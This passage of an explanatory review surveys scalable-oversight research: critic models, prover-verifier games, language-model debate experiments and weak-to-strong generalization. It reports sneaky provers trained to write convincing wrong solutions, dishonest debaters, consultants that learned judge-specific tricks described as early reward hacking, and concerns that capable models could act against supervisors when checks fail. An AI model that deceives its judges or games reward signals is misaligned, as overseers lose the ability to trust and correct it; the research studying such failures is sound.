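The critic may have had too little computing power for the task. The researchers had to ask ChatGPT for many attempts to find working solutions to problems that were hard enough to challenge people, but the critic wrote only one critique of each solution and often missed the bug. It was also an early version without the search procedure that later improved CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues expected that stronger critics might show a clearer benefit, as did Leike.

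This is the critic experiment most comparable to the debate studies at NYU, which also measured how often a judge chose the right answer. An even better test would be to train one model on ratings from people with critics and another on ratings from people without them, then compare the code the two models write, but McAleese and colleagues considered that too expensive. They also warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which might harm training more than scattered human errors do.

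### Training a model to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the answers themselves easier to judge. When they rewarded a model only for getting grade-school mathematics problems right, it became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training continued.

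In their alternative, a large model called the prover writes solutions for a much smaller model called the verifier. In its "helpful" role, the prover should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, a convincing but incorrect one. The verifier learns from known answers to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on a mixture that includes the prover's latest solutions, then train a new prover to convince it.

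The most effective reward scheme gave −1 to any solution that the verifier found less convincing than the average for that problem and role, whether or not it was correct. For a more convincing solution, the reward was its margin above the average if it was right or wrong as its role required, and a penalty of the same size if not.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People given 45 seconds to check the helpful prover's solutions also became faster and more accurate, although only the small verifier model had judged solutions during training. Leike found this the most surprising result and said it had made him much more optimistic about using small models in place of people in such experiments.

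By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though less often than those of the model trained only for accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Leike thought that letting the model work out the answer first and then write a separate explanation might avoid much of the loss, but the team had not tried this.

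The game depended on a suitable difference in size between the prover and the verifier. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were equal in size, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. The evidence about people is limited to simple problems, and the researchers acknowledge design flaws in their pilot study of how well people detected the sneaky solutions.

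The game involves an honest and a deceptive model, but it differs from debate because the provers never reply to each other and the judge sees one solution at a time, without knowing which role produced it. Kirchner and colleagues consider this closer to consultancy. The roles also depend on the correct answer, so training requires an answer key, whereas in OpenAI's 2018 debate proposal the judge's verdict alone determined the reward. The researchers compare their method to learning to check proofs for problems in NP, since it lacks the exchange between opponents that lets debate go beyond NP.

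These papers describe work up to July 2024, so they do not show how much effort OpenAI has since put into debate, critics or weak-to-strong training. OpenAI's 2026 experiments on alignment midtraining and beneficial traits also studied generalization but did not test whether a student can outperform a weak supervisor.

### Improving the supervisor or the student

Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic responded to Burns and colleagues' results in a post the month they were published, written with substantial help from researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He treated strengthening the supervisor and improving what a model learns from a weak supervisor as separate ways to solve the same problem. He thought researchers should combine the two freely and test each against the other.

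One of his combinations would suit OpenAI's methods well. A model criticizes two replies, then a person chooses between them and states how confident they are in the choice. A reward model then learns either from the confident choices alone or from all of them with an added confidence loss. In another combination, a person splits a task into parts and delegates them to a weak model. A stronger model learns from the results, which include some added random errors to give it more reason to learn the task than to imitate its supervisor.

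Researchers had a practical reason to study the approaches separately. A model at the level of GPT-2 can supply weak labels, but it cannot follow a debate or use a critique. In 2023, the models that could do so were close to the strongest available, so there was no large gap in ability to study. Radhakrishnan expected this obstacle to matter less as models improved.

Leike, then at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion in his post, also from December 2023. He suggested that a company could train a model with scalable oversight and then use a reward model from weak-to-strong training as an independent check, or do the reverse. A dishonest model would have to keep its story consistent across every check, which should become harder as checks are added.

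Leike roughly estimated how much each technique might contribute. The models he had in mind might have up to 10,000 times the effective computing power of a human-level model, or four factors of ten. Ordinary weak-to-strong training might cover one factor, and the fact that judging work is easier than doing it might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other techniques would need to cover the remaining one or two. He described the total as an educated guess with a wide margin of error.

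Leike and Radhakrishnan both worried about models that deliberately work against their supervisors. Leike pointed out that a very capable model would probably know when people could not check its answers, and that this would be a natural time for it to act against them. Radhakrishnan proposed testing methods on models that another team had trained to undermine them. He did not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong training would work on such models, though he did not consider the problem fatal.

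He also questioned whether developers would need to move from easy tasks to hard ones. Some difficult subjects, such as the design of secure cryptography, may already be easier to evaluate than AI safety research because people have worked on them for longer. A developer could train a model on those subjects with good supervision and hope that its behaviour carries over to safety research. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that increasing difficulty is an obstacle. When they trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models improved on moderately difficult puzzles but did no better than untrained ones on the hardest.

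A more basic objection is that weak-to-strong generalization is a setting for testing techniques rather than a technique itself. If models outgrow their raters, RLHF will train capable models on flawed labels anyway. On this view, the confidence loss and bootstrapping are techniques, and the experiment with two models measures how well they work. Some proposals to combine weak-to-strong generalization with debate or critiques then add little beyond the hope that the student will generalize well.

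Burns and colleagues use the term in both senses. They present their experiment as an analogy for studying human supervision and say researchers could use it to compare scalable oversight methods. Elsewhere they list weak-to-strong techniques alongside RLHF and constitutional AI as ways to align a model. The distinction matters because another lab can use OpenAI's test setting to evaluate debate or AI feedback without sharing OpenAI's hope that strong models will learn well from weak labels.

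## Language models as judges of debates, 2024 to 2026

By 2024, language models could follow an argument well enough for researchers to test debate with models in every role. Three groups published such experiments that year: one that included several Anthropic researchers, one at NYU, and one at Google DeepMind. Their main results on how much debate helps a weaker judge seem to conflict, but the judges were not all weaker in the same way.

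### Debaters with the story, judges without it

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reuses the hidden-story design of the NYU experiments, including the software that checks quotations. Khan worked at University College London, and four of his nine co-authors listed Anthropic as an affiliation. Each question came from the hard part of *QuALITY* and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

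Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy of the model acted as the expert. The judge, either a model or a person, did not see the story.

| What the judge received | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
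| A session with one consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A model that could read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time. Khan and colleagues borrowed the PGR measure from OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and a judge with the full story. This result is not comparable with OpenAI's figures, because it measures improvement in the judge, while OpenAI's figures measure the performance of a student that had learned from a weak supervisor.

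The human results come from 953 judgments of 47 questions by 21 people. The researchers selected these judges from 30 candidates for agreeing with one another and explaining themselves well. They ignored accuracy because a real supervisor would have no answer key to select judges with. Allowing the judges to question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, but the judges' stated confidence helped predict whether they were right. When the researchers discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

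Most mistakes had the same causes Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. In 67% of the debates judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they had failed to extract the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant.

### Selecting arguments for persuasiveness

The NYU team had seen signs that more skilful arguers make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, but had compared only two kinds of debater. Khan and colleagues created twenty kinds from four language models. Some debaters wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. That model had no access to the story or the right answer, so it could select only for persuasiveness. Other debaters revised their arguments after receiving a critique.

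The twenty debaters played a tournament that gave each an Elo rating. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher ratings. When each debater then argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate if the debater had a higher rating. For consultants, by contrast, selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for the truth, so they have more room to improve when they argue for something false. In a debate, an equally improved opponent can counter the stronger false argument.

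The contribution of the arguments themselves is less clear. The model judge was more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue, and it was least accurate when they could argue but not quote. Extra rounds did not help model judges either, and GPT-3.5, a weak judge, became noticeably less accurate after the second round. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the right passages to a judge that could not look for them, as in the first NYU experiment of 2022.

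Model judges' ratings may also be an imperfect measure of what persuades people. By those ratings, one version of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 was 139 points stronger than one version of GPT-3.5. Human judges did about equally well with both, and worse than with GPT-4-Turbo.

### Whether the title claimed too much

Some early readers objected that the title states a general law, while the evidence comes from one reading task in which the debaters know more than otherwise similar judges. One reader proposed changing "leads" to "led" because people in AI governance might read only the title and conclude that more persuasive AI is generally more truthful. Another thought the title was acceptable because titles must be short, but thought the abstract was misleading.

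The researchers accepted the criticism of the abstract. They agreed that *QuALITY* was a narrow domain and that debate needed testing in others, and they pointed to an appendix describing their own failures elsewhere. The conference version of the abstract names the *QuALITY* task, but the title is unchanged. This seems a reasonable correction for anyone who reads the abstract, but it does little for the reader the first critic had in mind.

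Another reader was surprised that "more persuasive" meant choosing among finished arguments, with no training involved. One of the researchers replied that picking the best of many samples approximates a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but that real training could push the debaters much further. It was therefore unclear whether the link between persuasiveness and accuracy would hold after such training.

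### Training debaters against themselves

Arnesen, Rein and Michael at NYU tested this later in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, that could read long stories. They first trained it to imitate debaters from the two earlier studies, both people and GPT-4 models.

The model then practised against copies of itself. On a debater's turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. After two turns, the judge read every resulting debate and gave its confidence in that debater's answer. The reward for a speech was the judge's average confidence across the debates that followed from it. Training then made the model more likely to write the speech with the higher reward in each pair.

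The usual form of this technique, called direct preference optimization, uses only the information that one speech was better than the other. Arnesen and colleagues also took account of how much better it was, by setting a target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech:

target preference = σ(γ · (r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two speeches, γ is a constant set to 7 for debate, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If one speech leaves the judge 70% confident and the other 50%, the target is σ(1.4), or about 80%. If the difference is only two percentage points, the target is about 53%, and the model learns little from the pair.

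The researchers used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, after fine-tuning it on people's verdicts from the earlier studies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. The researchers did not update the judge while training the debaters. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment with Claude 2, by contrast, the judge kept learning from the correct answers, and stronger debaters brought no clear benefit.

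The fully trained debater beat its untrained version in 82.5% of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the untrained ones, a small but statistically significant gain. Training never rewarded the debaters for making the judge accurate. Consultants trained the same way convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

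Arnesen and colleagues added two stronger versions of consultancy to find out why debate helped. In both, two consultants argued for different answers, and neither saw the other's case.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the nine-point difference between the first and last rows, seven points came from judges hearing a case for both answers, and at most two came from debaters being able to reply to each other. Judges were about as accurate after one round, in which nobody could reply, as after two. Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because they thought a lie would be easier to refute than to tell, but these results show little sign of that.

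Having an opponent during training may still have mattered. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had at the start. The trained consultants apparently quoted less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. When an untrained model, GPT-4o, judged the same systems, its rankings had a correlation with the original judge's of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned some tricks that worked on one particular judge, an early stage of reward hacking.

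### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

Both studies hid the story from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues asked whether debate would also help a judge who could see everything but was a weaker reasoner. They rewrote nine existing question sets so that each question had two possible answers, and drew 128 questions from each set.

| What was hidden from the judge | Questions |
|---|---|
| An article that the debaters could quote | *QuALITY* stories; facts from Wikipedia (BoolQ); graduate-level science with an expert's explanation (GPQA-extractive) |
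| Nothing, text only | School and college subjects (MMLU); programs that solve school mathematics problems (GSM8KQA); logic puzzles (PrOntoQA); common misconceptions (TruthfulQA); graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| Nothing, text and images | College questions with pictures (MMMU) |

The two science sets contain the same kind of question, but only one includes a hidden text. Bowman's NYU group had written the GPQA questions for future debates.

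Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro served as every debater and consultant. The judges, from weakest to strongest, were Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google; GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were roughly equal in ability; and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater submitted the most persuasive of four drafts. For comparison, each judge also answered the questions directly. When a question came with an article, the judge answered once without the article and once with it.

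Debate beat consultancy on all three types of task. Kenton and colleagues call this encouraging but consider consultancy a weak baseline, because half the consultants argue for a wrong answer. A judge who answers the question alone is a harder baseline to beat, at least when nothing is hidden from the judge. The next table compares how judges did after a debate with how they did alone, without the article.

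| Judge | Hidden article | Nothing hidden, text only | Nothing hidden, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

A judge that cannot read the article often has little information, and genuine quotations give it facts it could not otherwise get. But every judge did even better when it could read the article itself, so debate is worse than reading when there is time for the model to read the source.

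When the judge sees the same information as the debaters, they can add only reasoning, and one of them is arguing for a wrong answer. A judge that cannot tell sound reasoning from unsound gains nothing from the debate and may abandon a correct answer it would have reached alone. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to use the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. The researchers consider the two middle judges the best guide to real oversight. Only one of these showed a gain, and a p-value of 0.037 is modest evidence in a study with this many comparisons.

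A close reading of 24 wrong verdicts by the strongest judge supports this explanation. Twelve concerned logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge did not use this information. The other twelve concerned common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen an interpretation that favored its answer.

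Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on tasks with a hidden article, though less so than in the earlier studies. On the other text tasks, the debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in their effect on the judge's accuracy. Neither extra rounds nor choosing the best of four drafts helped. Kenton and colleagues see both results as mildly bad signs for debate as a training method, because selecting drafts was meant to imitate training and later rounds give each debater a chance to refute the other.

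The judges may have lacked practice. Developers tune language models to answer questions and seldom to weigh two opposing cases, so Kenton and colleagues suggested fine-tuning judges on debates. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) did this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. Before fine-tuning, a GPT-3.5 judge never exceeded the accuracy it could reach without a debate, whichever model was debating. After fine-tuning on debates between strong debaters, it could benefit from debate. But training on debates from a wider range of debaters produced no benefit, and the graduate-level science set was too small for fine-tuning.

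### When the AI chooses which answer to defend

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, Roger's version in which the consultant picks its own answer. They devised an "open debate" to match it, in which one debater defends the answer the model itself would give and the other opposes it. For both, they used only existing transcripts, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

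Debate then had a much smaller advantage. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on tasks with a hidden article, and about equally accurate on the others. But judges in open consultancy tended to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. Judges in open debate were somewhat worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

This matters even when overall accuracy is equal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The judge correctly approves 72 answers and correctly rejects 2, so its accuracy is 74%, but it also approves 18 wrong answers. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is again 74%, but it approves only 10 wrong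 answers. If the verdicts were used as rewards, training would reinforce almost twice as many of the model's errors under consultancy as under debate.

### Hidden information and weaker reasoning

The group with Anthropic researchers and the Google DeepMind group got consistent results wherever they ran similar tests, although a reader who compares only the abstracts might conclude that the first found that debate works and the second that it mostly does not. Kenton and colleagues reproduced the benefit on *QuALITY* with different models and extended it to other texts hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on tasks without a hidden text, where it mostly failed. Debates between GPT-4 models did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged copies of itself on ten sets of questions, debate outperformed the best ordinary prompting method only on TruthfulQA.

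Khan and colleagues recommended hiding the text from the judge partly for practical reasons. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debate, whereas one who already knows the subject can disregard it. Hiding the story also let them use the strongest available model as the judge, which mattered because weaker models were too easily misled by trivial points. Mathematics was less suitable because a model asked to defend a false answer often conceded, while a long story usually contained something it could quote. These were sensible reasons for choosing a test on which progress was possible, but the resulting task favoured debate.

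Experiments with information asymmetry test whether debate can extract facts from a party that may want to conceal them, while experiments with capability asymmetry test whether debate can help a weaker reasoner check difficult reasoning. In the 2018 theory, debate was supposed to do the second. Success at the first is still useful, because a future system may have read far more than its supervisor ever could, but the supervisor must be able to verify the evidence. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without their quotation checker, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story that the judge could not disprove.

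Reviewing a million-line program combines the two kinds of task. The reviewer has access to all the code but no time to read it all, so a debater who points to the right function supplies information, much as a quotation does. The reviewer must then work out whether that function is dangerous. The first step resembles *QuALITY*, and the second resembles the logic puzzles, on which judges failed in 2024 even with the flaw in front of them.

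### A critic that knows better than the judge

The models used as judges in 2024 reasoned poorly by later standards, and Khan and colleagues had expected that a new generation of models would make it worth testing capability asymmetry again, where the debaters are more capable than the judge. In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested it in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They hid only the official solution from the judge.

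Their format was looser than ordinary debate. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. No one had to defend an assigned answer, so the natural comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution without a critic.

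The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even when most solutions are correct. The researchers also examined transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem on its own.

| Task | Debater and judge | Problems each solved alone | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
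|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

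Debate helped three of the five pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the unaided judge could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The critic was clearly better at this in the three pairs that benefited, but no better than the judge in the other two. The size of the gap in problem-solving does not explain the results, since the first two pairs in the table have almost the same gap, about nine points, and only one of them benefited.

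The judge also had to check the critic's objection. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, for example, the judge can trace that input through the code. Judges in the successful pairs did such checking almost every time. Judges in the other pairs had less reason to rely on the critic, yet they checked less when one was present and tended to summarize what each side had said.

Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. A good critic and a diligent judge always occurred together, so the experiment cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The gain for the larger Qwen models also fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because the judge without a critic improved. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help as much as a critic, so the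 critic's benefit is unlikely to come from the additional computing power.

Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is the error that matters most for training. Exchanges after the critic's first statement brought no measurable improvement, and judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without them. The benefit therefore came from a single critique, which is closer to OpenAI's CriticGPT than to the long exchanges that OpenAI proposed in 2018. Elasky and colleagues point out that later rounds might still help in training, which they did not test.

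### Judges who already have an opinion

People are rarely as neutral about a question as the *QuALITY* judges were. An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used debates about little-known scientific and technical developments, about which people can easily hold false beliefs. One debate concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who thinks such aircraft never flew will probably assume the policy dealt only with exploratory research. About half the participants began with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. They chose between two specific statements, read a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

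Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among judges who questioned a single consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from uncertain judges changing their minds at random. The reported percentages imply that the debate group had about 90 judges, too few to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing or than the consultancy group's final score. The result favours debate, but it is weaker evidence than the 16-point rise alone would suggest.

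Combining several people's verdicts after the debate worked better. When the researchers weighted each judge's vote by confidence, groups improved from 45.8% to 65.3%. A live discussion among the judges after the debate did not help.

Model judges started from a very different position, because they had probably met most of the facts in training.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
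|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

To give the models something to correct, the researchers also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% when that model had been given a false belief. The researchers had told the models to respond from the assigned viewpoint but also to give it up if the arguments were strong enough, so some judges may have been following the first instruction instead of weighing the debate.

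The researchers suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. This fits Google DeepMind's 2024 results and the collapse in the small Gemma model's accuracy. The human judges are harder to explain, because they improved even though the study assumes their gap was the widest. General ability may be the wrong measure of the gap. The people knew little about the topics but could presumably follow a short argument in plain English, while Gemma could answer many of the questions correctly without a debate but switched to wrong answers after reading one. The study did not vary knowledge and the ability to follow an argument separately, so this explanation is a guess.

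## Weak-to-strong research outside OpenAI

OpenAI released the code for its 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, by Burns and colleagues, so universities and other companies could repeat them on public models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that weak-to-strong research has the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers.

### Replications with public models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B to label training data for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. It tested them on 25 datasets, most of which OpenAI had also used. Four were uninformative because every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, Llama always outperformed Qwen after training on its labels.

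EleutherAI's attempts to improve on ordinary training mostly failed. It had the student relabel the training data for a fresh copy of itself, removed labels that conflicted with patterns in the student's internal activity, and changed the loss. OpenAI's confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI had also found that this loss made little difference when the gap in size between supervisor and student was this small.

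EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out almost everything the student knows about these tasks. But the results varied a lot between datasets, so a developer would still need some trustworthy labels to check whether a student had generalized well.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

The main theoretical account comes from Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They relate the student's gain to its "misfit", which is how much it still disagrees with the supervisor's labels after training on them:

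student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each error is the average squared distance from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12.

In the geometric argument, all the patterns of answers that the student could learn form a region that contains the truth but not the supervisor's labels. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to those labels. If the region is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, that point is closer to the truth than the labels are. The student improves on its supervisor because it cannot reproduce some of the supervisor's mistakes. This fits OpenAI's finding that the gain almost disappeared when the student could easily copy its supervisor.

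A developer could measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. However, the bound holds only if the student can learn the truth, which nobody could confirm for a task whose answers can't be checked. A student may also disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is right.

Xu, Yao and colleagues derived a similar relationship in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), without requiring the region to be convex. In their analysis, a student is more likely to improve if it approximates an average over possible supervisors instead of copying one. They also found that it can help to make the student's predictions more decisive, as OpenAI's confidence loss does.

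In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and end up right 75% of the time. They attribute the gain to the two models knowing different things.

Moniri and Hassani give a mathematical version of this idea in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). The supervisor learns an easy, specialized skill from fine-tuning and passes it on to a student that already has harder, more general skills from pretraining. Training for too long on the supervisor's labels can make the student forget those general skills. This may be one reason OpenAI's students often became more accurate at first and then less accurate.

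### Filtering the weak labels

Filtering worked much better in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) than it had for EleutherAI, probably because the *Trust Functions* researchers used some correct labels. They trained a small network on a dataset with known answers to predict whether an answer was right from the supervisor's internal activity at the end of it. The network then scored the supervisor's labels on other datasets of the same kind, and the student trained only on the highest-scoring labels.

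The researchers trained eight student models on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, comparing filtered weak labels with correct labels. The filtered weak labels did about as well for five students, better for one and worse for two. The network became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so it helps most when people can check similar questions.

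Uzunoğlu and colleagues' recovery percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, because they use the student's accuracy before training as the floor, while OpenAI uses the supervisor's accuracy. In one pairing, the supervisor was right 52.6% of the time and the untrained student 79.4%. Training raised the student's accuracy to 86.0% with unfiltered weak labels, 87.1% with filtered ones and 87.0% with correct ones. By their measure, the unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the gap between the untrained student and the student trained on correct labels. By OpenAI's measure, the figure would be 97%, but the untrained student would already have recovered 78%.

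Some of the newest methods, as *Allspark* (2026) describes them, compare the weak model before and after reinforcement learning and teach the student the change, rather than having it imitate the weak model's answers.

### Debate as help for the weak supervisor

Leike and Radhakrishnan had both suggested combining weak-to-strong training with methods that improve the supervisor. Lang, Huang and Li of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab tested one such combination in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). They call it the first demonstration of its kind, but in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), a weak model had already read debates before labelling science questions.

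In the Alibaba experiment, two copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters argue for three turns about whether an answer is correct. The researchers add the debate transcripts to the questions and use them, with correct labels, to train four weak models with 7 billion parameters each. Each weak model sees a different set of debates, and the researchers average the four models' predictions to label new questions. They then train the 14-billion-parameter model on these labels, which its own debates helped produce.

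| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, labels made with debate | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary and with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 44%, 77% |
| Facts from Wikipedia (BoolQ) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 51%, 69% |
| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% | 30%, 57% |
| Preferred chat replies (AnthropicHH) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% | 35%, 70% |

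The improvements in PGR look large because the floor and ceiling are only two to four percentage points apart. On the science questions, debate added 1.1 points of accuracy. The last row means very little, since even the model trained on correct labels did about as well as guessing. The published tables also give no margins of error.

Most of the benefit came from using four weak models that read different debates. With one weak model reading one debate per question, PGR was 50% on the science questions, compared with 44% without debate, and did not improve on chat replies. Four models that all read the same debates did only slightly better than one. Debate also beat consultancy on every task, but Lang and colleagues do not make clear whether the consultancy version also used four models.

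In the paper's sample debate, one debater falsely claims that electromagnets are too weak to lift heavy objects such as scrap iron. The honest debater mostly repeats that people use them to lift magnetic materials, which is not a strong refutation. Debates longer than three turns made the student less accurate. The experiment shows that the combination can work, but the small gains are weak evidence that it justifies the computation needed to run several debates for every question.

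### Anthropic's training without labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training data, without a supervisor. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, including Burns and Leike, who had worked on OpenAI's 2023 paper. The paper describes this approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the researchers ignore the weak human labels.

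Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that make sense together. In one small example, the model labels four statements as true or false. The first two are that honesty is more harmless than lying, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a program's tests. The other two are the reverse of these. A statement and its reverse cannot both be true. Among the labellings that follow this rule, the model favours the one that marks the first two statements as true, because the same idea of harmlessness explains both.

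ICM gives each set of labels a score:

U = α · P − I

The model estimates the probability of each label given all the others, and P is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search begins with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To help avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search continues. The model then trains on the final labels.

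| Task | Accuracy with ICM labels | Accuracy with the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught well. The researchers at first thought their results were too good to be true, and one of them repeated the work on a different model with separate code. They also tested whether the models were just tolerating bad labels, and found that labels as accurate as ICM's but with randomly placed errors worked less well.

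ICM cannot teach a model an arbitrary preference. When the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance at finding it. Even an unreliable supervisor could have given the model some information about that preference. People would also still have to check that the model's concept of helpfulness, for example, was the one they intended, and the researchers suggest using scalable oversight for this. They also propose using ICM in constitutional AI, to label which replies follow the principles.

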